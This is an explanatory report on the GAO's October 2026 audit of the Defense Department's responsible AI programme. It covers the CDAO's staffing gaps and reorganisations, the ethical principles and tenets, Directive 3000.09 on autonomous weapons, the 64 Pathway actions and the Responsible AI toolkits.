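# The GAO's October 2026 report on responsible AI oversight at the Pentagon

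## The report, its authors and the Pentagon offices it examines

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Department of Defense (DOD) had carried out only part of its responsible AI programme. The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads the work and has supported it since 2022, but has problems with collaboration and staffing, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026 only three of the ten posts authorised for responsible AI were filled, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and four of the ten officials GAO surveyed said their AI projects' requirements did not align with the department's guidelines. The department's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until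 August 2025, and 29 of 64 planned actions were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

### GAO and its review

GAO works for Congress rather than the president. According to its *Reports & Testimonies* page, requests for its reports must come from congressional committees, subcommittees or members. GAO also does work that a public law or committee report requires. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year to set defence policy, and the committees that draft the bills publish reports that explain them and give agencies instructions. The review of DOD began with Senate Report 118-188, which accompanied a bill for the fiscal 2025 act and includes a provision for GAO to review how DOD implements and oversees its responsible AI guidance, among other things.

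GAO therefore assessed DOD against a standard that DOD had written for itself. An audit of this kind can establish that an office lacks staff or that a plan is behind schedule, but determining whether a particular targeting system works well enough to use in combat would require technical testing.

The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, and the department changed a good deal in that time. A new administration took office in January 2025. It moved the CDAO to a lower place in the hierarchy that August, and in January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. (The administration also calls DOD the Department of War, which is why that name appears in the strategy's title.)

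GAO's survey closed on 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The memo that moved the CDAO has the same date, so the survey answers date from the earlier arrangement. GAO's summaries of the ten projects include information up to March 2026, and the figures on staffing and unfinished actions are from after the move.

GAO published the results as a "Q&A report", with questions as headings, such as "Who in DOD implements Responsible AI?", each answered in the text below it. The report is 24 pages long, while the quick-read products described on GAO's *Reports* page are generally two pages at most. It also contains formal recommendations, two of them to the Secretary of Defense.

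### Maven and the count of 378 use cases

DOD defines AI broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. These tasks include recognising patterns, learning from experience and making predictions, whether the software runs on a desktop computer or steers a vehicle. AI is counted by "use case", a specific setting in which someone uses it.

GAO gives the example of Maven, a flagship AI project that DOD established in 2017 to process imagery and video. The software detects, identifies and characterises objects and features in this material, then extracts the results. Military commands use the results to locate objects and to direct analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. Human analysts still examine the activity, but the software's output affects where they look first, and an object it misses may go unexamined. This is one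 reason the department's guidelines put so much emphasis on testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

The Maven name now also belongs to a much larger product, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir Technologies built. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. Its use has grown quickly in 2026, largely because DOD's leadership directed that it become a program of record, an established acquisition program with its own funding.

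CDAO officials told GAO that DOD had reported 378 such uses as of February 2026. The officials thought the true total was probably higher, because they had used the data available that month and were still seeking more, EconoTimes reported. Outsiders also have no routine filing to check the figure against. DOD is exempt from the requirement that other federal agencies submit inventories of their AI use cases, as GAO noted in a 2025 report on generative AI.

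Even a complete count of use cases would be only a rough guide to how much AI the department uses. A single entry could be a prototype with a handful of testers or GenAI.mil, a website that offers generative AI tools to DOD's military, civilian and contract staff and reached one million unique users in 2026, according to CDAO's *Organization* page. The ten use cases GAO surveyed are less than 3% of the reported total, and GAO does not claim they represent the rest.

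### Central policy, scattered execution

"Responsible AI" is DOD's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. Its guidelines consist of five ethical principles from 2020, six priority areas or "tenets" from 2021, and a 2022 plan called the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), which assigns 64 actions to named offices. The department's reasons are practical as well as ethical. The Pathway says uncertainty makes people hesitant to adopt AI, so systems they can trust will spread faster.

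CDAO officials described the division of labour to GAO as federated. The abbreviation CDAO refers to both the officer and the office. Under the Pathway, the CDAO leads all work on DOD's adoption of AI, including Responsible AI and the ethical principles. A separate DOD directive, the CDAO's charter, gives the officer primary responsibility for overseeing policy on developing and deploying AI. The office also provides strategic guidance and services such as training.

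Components are largely responsible for carrying out the guidelines. A component is an organisation within DOD, such as a military service, a defence agency or a combatant command (a headquarters that directs forces in a region or for a particular function). Under the Pathway, components are responsible for specific actions and are expected to identify the resources, staff and expertise themselves. According to CDAO officials, one of the first actions components completed was designating or hiring Responsible AI leads to support work on the others.

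DOD's 2023 strategy for data, analytics and AI gives components even more discretion. They are to implement it according to their missions, the relevant laws and their own assessment of how mature they are. GAO judged that DOD had met one of its earlier recommendations by building the principles of GAO's AI Accountability Framework into the strategy.

A sensible argument for working this way is that an intelligence agency and an infantry command have different problems with AI, and each knows its own systems better than a Pentagon policy office can. But the office responsible for the policy does not control most of the people who have to apply it. It can issue guidance, train staff and bring components together to compare problems. If a component has nobody to spare for one of its actions, that action is likely to wait. Much therefore depends on how well the centre can advise and coordinate,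 and GAO found weaknesses in both functions.

GAO identified three offices within CDAO that play significant roles:

- **The Responsible AI Division** had the task of speeding up adoption by building trust, through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring of AI systems. It was also supposed to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. This is the unit with seven of its ten posts vacant.
- **The Policy Branch** plans to write new AI policy or adjust what exists, in line with guidance from the executive branch. It uses what officials call policy "sandboxes". In software, a sandbox is an isolated space for trying out code. Here the term means an effort, involving several agencies, to assess AI use cases against existing DOD policy and find gaps in the policy, risks, and issues with safety or performance.
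- **The Capabilities and Development Branch** plans to gather lessons from Responsible AI tools and best practices across DOD and share them, so that they can inform policy.

All of these descriptions come from CDAO officials. Those of the two branches largely describe intentions, although the sandboxes are already in use. GAO, oddly, uses the past tense ("was") to describe the Responsible AI Division's task. CDAO was restructuring at the time, and its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the division's vacancies during that process.

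CDAO also runs AI programmes, including the Maven Smart System, so it is responsible both for getting AI into use quickly and for overseeing whether DOD develops and uses it responsibly. DOD would say that these aims support each other, and the Pathway makes that case in its discussion of trust. The aims can still compete for the same managers' attention. Bot Mutiny reported that CDAO officials blamed the council's long gap in meetings on other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit.

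### From the Joint AI Center to the Super Intelligence Office

DOD has rearranged its AI leadership several times since 2018. The Congressional Research Service describes the changes in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In June 2018 the department created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its Chief Information Officer. The centre was to bring AI into operational use, coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, and lead larger efforts on shared problems such as predictive maintenance, disaster relief and the health of service members.

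In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered the creation of the CDAO to succeed the centre, which DOD closed in 2022. The new office combined the centre with the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and a data analytics programme called Advana. It also had a higher standing, reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second most senior official. Hicks later said the aim was an "empowered" CDAO.

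Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, reversed part of this on 14 August 2025 by placing the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer. In his memo, Feinberg presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan. He said it was meant to put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official, connect research more closely with operations, and deliver new capabilities faster. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion".

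The change put the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering between the CDAO and the Deputy Secretary, to whom the CDAO used to report directly. The CDAO's legal duties stayed the same, and a defence official told MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, that the move would add no layers of review. For Responsible AI, however, the CDAO's access to senior leaders may matter more than its formal duties. A Deputy Secretary issued the 2021 tenets and, if a service neglected its part of the Pathway, the CDAO could formerly go straight to the Deputy Secretary, who has authority over the services. Now the CDAO must first raise the matter with the under secretary, who has many other responsibilities and to whom the Army and the Navy do not report.

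Opinions on the move differ, and there is little evidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Joint AI Center, argued that taking an office away from the deputy signals to the force that "This isn't a priority", whatever the intention. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's second-ranking official, took the opposite view in May 2026. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he described the consolidation under the chief technology officer as an opportunity to "move much more quickly". He was speaking for the office concerned, and about the speed of delivering AI rather than about oversight.

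The closest precedent, the Defense Innovation Unit, supports Shanahan's view. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, also once reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Senior defence officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence", and Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider a similar arrangement for the CDAO.

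Hegseth reorganised the department's technology offices again in January 2026. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he found the rationale attractive. But he said the division of responsibilities between the chief technology officer, the CDAO and two neighbouring offices had become less clear, and he predicted friction.

On 13 November 2026, a month after GAO's report, DOD announced that it had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September directing agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies. DOD said existing programmes would continue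 without interruption. The guidelines and GAO's findings use the name CDAO.

The rebranding has made the office's work harder to follow. Before it, CDAO's *Leadership* page listed nine officials, including a deputy for policy, but nobody with Responsible AI in their title. By late November, the redesigned website named only Mapes and the head of the office, Cameron Stanley. Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System and did not provide an updated account of how the office is organised.

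## The principles and tenets that make up the guidelines

DOD's responsible AI guidelines grew out of two short memos. On 21 February 2020, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the five AI Ethical Principles. They were based on recommendations that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, made after 15 months of consultation with AI experts, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. On 26 May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in another memo and added six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice.

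The five principles apply to all of DOD's AI, at any scale, in office work and in combat. A tool that sorts invoices and a drone that picks out tanks have to meet the same principles, although the work needed to meet them will differ a good deal.

### The five principles

The Department of Defense (2021) set out the principles as follows in Hicks's memo:

- **Responsible.** DOD's people must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. A project team needs to know who answers for each decision, because nobody can pass the blame to the software.
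- **Equitable.** The department must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A team should check, for example, whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. The principle calls for steps rather than a particular result.
- **Traceable.** The relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates. Methods, data sources and design documents must be open to audit, so a team has to keep good records from the start.
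- **Reliable.** Each system must have explicit, well-defined uses. Testing must cover its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses, for as long as the system exists. A team that has tested software for one job can't simply offer it for another.
- **Governable.** Engineers must design a system to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to disengage it or switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

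Two of the principles use the word "appropriate", which the memo does not define. US policy on autonomous weapons uses the same word about human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the government has explained that the word is deliberately flexible in that policy because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. Such flexibility is reasonable for principles that cover both invoices and missiles, but it gives an auditor very little to measure a project against.

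### The six tenets

The principles mostly describe what an AI system should be like and how people should use it. The tenets describe what DOD has to do as an organisation to get such systems. (The division isn't perfect, as the equitable principle is also an instruction to the department.)

| Tenet | What DOD has to do | What this means for a project team |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI governance | Set up oversight and accountability, both centrally and within components, and explain its policies and incentives clearly | Someone outside the team checks its work |
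| Warfighter trust | Train users and create a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users | The team plans for testing, training and monitoring |
| AI product and acquisition lifecycle | Develop tools, policies and guidance for managing risk throughout the acquisition of an AI product | The team keeps managing risks after the design stage |
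| Requirements validation | Include Responsible AI in all applicable AI requirements | The principles become part of what the system must do |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with universities, industry, other agencies and allies, and promote shared norms | The team may have to work to standards that partners share |
| AI workforce | Recruit, train and keep people who understand Responsible AI | The team has experts to call on |

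In military purchasing, "requirements" are formal statements of what a system must be able to do. Contractors build to them, and testers test against them. If a principle is missing from the requirements, a team that is short of money or time can easily drop it. The tenet also covers requirements that go to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers who review what the services need in common.

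Hicks's memo set several deadlines for things such as training, plans and reports. The final version of the Pathway, for instance, was due within 150 days, in October 2021, but DOD issued it in 2022. The memo set no deadline for AI projects to comply with the principles and no penalty for projects that didn't.

### A target recognition system as an example

GAO examined automatic target recognition, among other uses. Suppose a team is building this kind of software for an unarmed surveillance drone. The software scans the drone's video, draws a box around anything that looks like a rocket launcher, and gives each box a confidence score. An analyst reviews the boxes and decides which to report.

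To make this system traceable, the team needs records of where the training images came from, who labelled them and how each version of the software differs from the last. If the software later marks a row of fuel trucks as launchers, investigators can check whether the training images included any fuel trucks. The analysts also need to understand the software well enough to know, for example, that a score of 90% may not mean it is right nine times out of ten, especially over terrain that was missing from the training images. The principle does not clearly require the software to explain each box, because the wording on transparency concerns methods, data and documents.

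Making the system governable includes detecting when it goes wrong in use. The team could track how often analysts reject the boxes and send an alert if rejections suddenly rise, as might happen after the first snowfall. Someone must also be able to switch the boxes off. An off switch is easy to build, but using it requires enough analysts to search the video by eye. A unit that has cut its staff because of the software may be unable to work without it.

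The requirements validation tenet would turn these features into written requirements. One might require the contractor to hand over the training data records, and another might require that an analyst be able to turn off the boxes without losing the video. Under the warfighter trust tenet, testers would check that the off switch works and measure the error rate in snow and smoke, and the team would plan how to monitor the software in the field and collect complaints from analysts. The lifecycle tenet gives the team a reason to repeat this work when the software changes. The team also depends on DOD's progress with the workforce and governance tenets, because an alert is of little use unless somebody understands it and has the authority to act on it.

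Neither list includes an acceptable error rate or a time limit for switching a system off, so the team and its component have to choose the numbers, which makes the requirements especially important. In the drone example, a mismatch between requirements and tenets, of the kind four officials reported to GAO, could leave testers with no agreed way to decide whether the software had passed.

### Memos, instructions and directives

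Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". Czyz said DOD had signalled that its people should implement them.

DOD's formal policy documents include directives and instructions. A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities across the department, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs it. An instruction usually comes from an official one level down, such as an under secretary, and often contains detailed procedures for that official's field. Both remain in force until DOD changes or cancels them. A senior official can announce a policy or give an order more quickly with a memo, but officials may overlook it after the signer leaves.

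Hicks's memo gave orders to the department's senior leaders. Directive 3000.09, DOD's policy on autonomous weapons, is easier to enforce than the memo, even though Hicks also approved its current version. This is mainly because the directive specifies who must approve a weapon and when, and it is much easier to tell that a project has skipped an approval than that a team has broken a tenet.

Neither document is a law. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can have directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without approval from Congress. The expert is right about approval, but "quietly" is too strong for Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fiscal 2026 act also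 requires that Congress be notified of any waiver of the directive. Neither provision mentions the 2020 and 2021 memos.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

DOD first issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012. The current version, from January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a missile that searches for any tank of a certain model would be autonomous.

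The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to control each shot. The Congressional Research Service interprets this judgment as broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although some news reports have said it does.

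The directive sets detailed requirements for design and testing. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. After a weapon enters service, its owners must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

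Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous ones and operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that these systems fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

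For weapons, the directive also gives the ethical principles a firmer basis than a memo. It quotes all five and requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them and with the Pathway. Senior officials must check this at both reviews. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite, which added the principles, expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on autonomous weapons. So Czyz's comment describes the tenets fairly, but it would understate the principles' standing in weapons projects.

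Under the directive, the CDAO must also work with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, now the CDAO's superior, on "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. The drone team lacked this kind of detail.

Much of DOD's AI falls outside the directive, however. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, or anything that is not a weapon system, such as GenAI.mil and software for logistics or office work.

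The directive can cover target-recognition software, depending on whether the software is part of a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator. If the software in the example were part of an armed drone, it would be subject to the directive's testing rules, though not to senior review. On an unarmed surveillance drone, the same software would probably fall outside the directive, even if an analyst passed its findings to an artillery unit that fired on the targets minutes later. The principles and tenets would still apply to it, but only through the memos and the Pathway.

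Some people want to close this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would have DOD extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, goes further in *Defining Autonomy*, arguing that DOD should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

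In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether DOD met it.

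The new version must be consistent with the president's memorandum, which calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllable to mean that people can monitor and correct a system, which is close to governable. It also holds commanders accountable for meeting its obligations on privacy and civil liberties. But none of its four terms closely matches traceable, and where it mentions bias, it prohibits "ideological bias" rather than unintended bias. If the update dropped the passage that quotes the five principles, the principles would lose their current standing in weapons projects.

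Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask about the update. In the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he argued that significantly weakening safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting some rules into law. Its version of the defence bill emphasises human judgment and responsibility but also urges DOD to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

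### Whether trust speeds up adoption

Hicks's memo gave several reasons for responsible AI, including civil liberties, the nation's values and partnerships abroad. Another was that people adopt systems sooner when they trust them, which is likely to appeal most to a military trying to move quickly.

The memo contains only part of this argument. In it, the Department of Defense stated that a "trusted ecosystem" improves military capabilities and builds confidence among users and the public, but it wrote of accelerating only the adoption of Responsible AI. A year later, the Pathway made the stronger claim that trust would speed up the adoption of AI itself. GAO accepts this reasoning at the start of its report, where it calls responsible development critical if warfighters are to adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

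Little evidence supports the claim. The memo contains no data, and GAO cites none when it summarises the Pathway's case. DOD could test it by comparing how quickly units adopt well-tested and poorly tested systems, or by asking people why they stopped using a tool.

The claim is still plausible. Analysts who have seen software mark fuel trucks as launchers several times may start ignoring what it marks, and good test results from similar terrain might persuade them to try it again. But adoption doesn't depend only on trust. Orders from DOD's leaders helped spread the Maven Smart System, though orders can't ensure that people use software well.

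People can also trust a system too much. If analysts rely on poor software, faster adoption will spread its mistakes. The warfighter trust tenet addresses this by calling for AI that is "trusted and trustworthy". Testing and monitoring help make a system trustworthy even if they delay it, so the case for them does not depend on the claim about speed. But DOD took a risk by relying on that claim, because leaders who decide that testing delays AI more than distrust does could use the same argument to test less.

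## The 64 planned actions and the 29 left unfinished

The Pathway, which Hicks signed in June 2022, was DOD's plan for turning the six tenets into assigned work. In April 2026, CDAO's records still listed 29 of the plan's 64 actions (45%) as unfinished, according to EconoTimes's report on GAO's review.

### How the Pathway divides the work

The plan sets a goal for each tenet. For warfighter trust, the goal is for operators to understand the technology well enough to have justified confidence in it. For requirements validation, the goal is to ensure that AI meets real operational needs and that its risks are addressed in the process. These goals are too broad to carry out directly, so the Pathway divides them into 64 actions, which it calls "lines of effort", and assigns each to particular offices. GAO describes many of the actions as developing tools, processes and resources to help teams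 apply the ethical principles at every stage of an AI system's life.

Components finished appointing Responsible AI leads early, which was a sensible place to start because the other actions needed people to carry them out. According to DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a website for project teams, the Responsible AI Division coordinates the 64 actions, but the leads and their teams in the components are responsible for them. However, a short-staffed component could meet the appointment requirement by giving the title to somebody who already had a full-time job.

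Other actions were to produce things that project teams could use, and CDAO has been collecting the results in the toolkit. In CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the office listed several products that it still planned to add:

- templates for data, model and system "cards", which are short standard documents describing, for example, what a model was trained on and how well it performs
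- templates for analysing the harm a system might cause
- an acquisition toolkit with standard contract language
- a guidebook for "red-teaming" the way people and machines work together, which means deliberately trying to make the combination fail.

CDAO also planned to expand its guide to AI risk into a full risk management framework during fiscal 2024, together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards.

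Some of these jobs are much harder than others. A small team could draft a model card template in a few weeks. Contract language has to satisfy lawyers, contracting officers and companies that would rather not reveal how they trained their models, but it could also do more good. Bot Mutiny reported that an Air Force response to GAO's survey cited a lack of transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics of companies' proprietary models. The best time to secure that information is before signing the contract.

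The workforce tenet involves some of the largest tasks. To recruit, train and keep AI experts, DOD needs to know which of its people are experts and which positions need them. In December 2023, GAO found that the department couldn't fully identify either. GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

### What the Responsible AI Toolkit asks of a team

The toolkit is the Pathway's best known product, and CDAO calls it the plan's cornerstone. CDAO released it in November 2023 and describes it as a "key deliverable" in the announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). Its two main parts are a series of questions that follow a project from its first proposal to its use in the field, and a list of more than 70 tools that help answer them. Most of the tools were existing open-source software. CDAO did not endorse this software, and teams still had to get it approved in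 the normal way. CDAO called this version of the toolkit a "minimum viable product", a term software companies use for the simplest version worth releasing.

The questions belong to an assessment called SHIELD, after the initials of its six steps. The team building target recognition software for an unarmed surveillance drone, the example from the previous section, might go through them like this:

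1. **Set foundations.** The team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, and thinks through what could go wrong. It writes each risk down as a short "statement of concern", such as "The software may mistake fuel trucks for rocket launchers."
2. **Hone operationalizations.** The team decides how to measure each concern. Here it might choose the share of fuel trucks that the software marks as launchers, with separate figures for clear ground and snow.
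3. **Improve and innovate.** It tries to reduce the problem, perhaps by adding pictures of fuel trucks to the training data.
4. **Evaluate status.** It measures again to see whether the change worked.
5. **Log for traceability.** It checks that its records are in order and passes on lessons that other teams could use.
6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** Once the software is in use, the team watches for signs that its performance is getting worse.

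The statements of concern are carried through all six steps, so a concern raised in the first month should still be on the list when the drone flies. Each item also lists the team members responsible or accountable for it, so people should be less likely to assume that someone else has checked the fuel trucks.

DoD illustrates the toolkit with a project much like this one. A team whose software detects and tracks objects wants to satisfy the governable principle, which includes detecting unintended consequences. The toolkit points the team to methods for estimating how well the software can judge a particular image. One of these, out-of-distribution detection, flags images that are unlike the training data. On the drone, it could flag images from the first snowfall, so analysts wouldn't have to discover the problem from a run of bad boxes. DoD says such tools address only part of the principle.

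The toolkit labels some questions "gate", meaning that a team is supposed to settle them before it moves to the next stage. A shortened version contains only the most critical items, including the gates. DoD says project teams will sometimes have to define the gates more concretely themselves, including any thresholds, because they know their own field best. The drone team therefore gets a good procedure for choosing an acceptable error rate but still has to choose the rate itself. DoD promised that later versions of the toolkit would suggest benchmarks and test metrics for common uses.

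More importantly, DoD describes the toolkit as voluntary, with no legal or policy authority of its own. A team can use all of it, a single tool or none. The toolkit is also a self-assessment, so a team that is behind schedule decides for itself whether it has passed a gate, unless its component has arranged for somebody else to check.

DoD does offer teams an incentive to use the toolkit. The paperwork from it can help a project through its legal review and the review that software needs before it can run on military networks. It can also help a weapon through the reviews in Directive 3000.09, which check for consistency with the ethical principles and the Pathway. The incentive is therefore strong for the makers of an autonomous weapon and weaker for the team with the unarmed drone.

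DoD points out that good documentation lets a project under scrutiny quickly show its "due diligence." This incentive also carries some risk, because a careless team could fill in the answers shortly before a review to defend decisions it had already made. The reviewer might find it hard to tell those answers from records that a conscientious team had kept all along.

### The version for generative AI

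The Pathway predates ChatGPT by five months and does not account for the rush to use generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. DOD later issued a memo of guidelines and guardrails for this technology, and CDAO built a second toolkit to help teams follow it. CDAO released the toolkit publicly on 11 December 2024, according to its announcement, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

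The generative AI toolkit has the same structure as the first and much of the same content. CDAO added or changed questions and included 33 more tools for risks specific to generative AI. It also wrote a screening guide that helps teams decide, before they start, whether generative AI suits the job. For example, a supply office that wants a chatbot to report how many spare engines it has might conclude that an ordinary database search would be better, because a chatbot could make up the number. The guide may be the most valuable part of either toolkit. A team can avoid many risks by choosing simpler software, but it is unlikely to reconsider using generative AI after a year of work.

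Radha Plumb, who led CDAO at the time, said turning the rules into a toolkit would help DOD deploy the new technology quickly. CDAO planned to merge the contents into the main toolkit.

The dates only partly support officials' claim that work on a generative AI toolkit caused the Working Council's long gap in meetings. The gap lasted another eight months after the toolkit's launch, although CDAO may have spent some of that time on updates.

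### The 2023 strategy and the Inspector General

While components were working through the Pathway, DOD gave them another plan to carry out. On 2 November 2023 Hicks published the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which replaced DOD's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. It covers much more than responsible AI, including a unified approach to data and AI, a skilled workforce, rapid experiments and closer work with allies. It also calls for developers, users and testers to give each other constant feedback, partly to make AI more secure, ethical and trustworthy.

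The strategy required CDAO to write an implementation plan. DOD's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, examined the office's progress from January 2023 to June 2024 and published the results that November in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024). The plan was still a draft when the evaluation ended. CDAO officials attributed this to the strategy taking longer to finish than they expected.

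CDAO's charter was much further behind. In February 2022 the Deputy Secretary gave CDAO and the office that manages DOD's policy documents until 1 June of that year to issue a directive setting out CDAO's role. Two years after the deadline, the directive and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policy.

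The delay left CDAO and the Chief Information Officer in disagreement about what counted as infrastructure. CDAO was responsible for "digital infrastructure" that would help components use AI, and the Chief Information Officer for DOD's information systems. The Inspector General also found more than 60 documents, including directives and strategic guidance, that DOD still assigned to the four organisations that had merged into CDAO in 2022. The new drafts would have incorporated or cancelled only six of them.

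CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it objected to some of the findings. Its acting deputy for policy, John Turner, wrote that the office had already emailed its implementation guidance to data leaders across the department. (He dated the email to March 2023, but he must have meant 2024, since the strategy did not exist until November 2023.) He argued that the guidance needed no separate approval because Hicks had signed the strategy, and he said a working group was already following it. He called the claim that DOD might not be getting the full benefits of AI "credible", but suggested blaming the department's "organizationally siloed structure". The Inspector General declined to adopt that wording because it had gathered no evidence for it.

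CDAO then supplied a final version of the guidance, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation about the plan but left open the one about the directive and the instruction. DOD has since issued the directive.

The Inspector General was told that slow coordination and too few staff had delayed other work. It did not audit the Pathway's 64 actions, but the same problems would delay them too, and CDAO's Responsible AI team was also short-staffed.

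### How much the figure of 29 can show

If 29 of the 64 actions were unfinished, DOD had completed 35 in the 46 months since June 2022, or about nine a year. At that rate, it would finish the rest in mid-2029. This projection is rough. DOD may well have done the easiest actions first, as it did when it appointed leads, in which case the remaining ones would take longer.

The projection also treats all actions as equal. The 35 finished actions could represent most of the work or a small part of it, and an unfinished action could be nearly done or not yet started. Neither EconoTimes nor Bot Mutiny names the 29 in its account of GAO's findings. Their spread across the tenets matters because a backlog in testing or requirements could affect every project in the department, while one in outreach to universities would worry few people. One clue is that the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman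 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told GAO it had trouble coordinating its share of the Pathway.

The meaning of "finished" is also unclear. The label comes from CDAO's records, and another office can judge the same document differently. CDAO considered its guidance to be in force from the day it sent the email, while the Inspector General called it a draft until receiving a final version. CDAO released the toolkit in 2023 but describes it as a "living document" that it will keep improving, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether it is complete.

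However, CDAO had little reason to exaggerate its own backlog, so the figure is fairly good evidence that DOD fell well short of its plan. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of DOD's AI, because a completed action need not change any project. For example, the toolkit exists, but according to a Marine Corps response to GAO's survey, Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, so a team working there could not have used them. Some components may also have good safeguards that aren't in the Pathway, and the generative AI toolkit may not count towards the 64 at all.

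Better measures would include how many projects used the toolkit, how often a gate stopped one of them, and whether the software that reached the field made fewer serious mistakes as a result. The 2023 strategy called for indicators based on outcomes. In the spring of 2024, representatives of 44 DOD organisations met twice to work on them, and they were due to report to a senior CDAO council at the end of that fiscal year and then every year. Their work covered the whole strategy, but a similar effort for responsible AI would be more informative than a count of finished actions.

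### Whether later strategies overtook the plan

DOD may have left some of the 29 actions unfinished because it no longer wants them. AI has changed a lot in the four years since the Pathway, and DOD has issued two department-wide strategies in that time.

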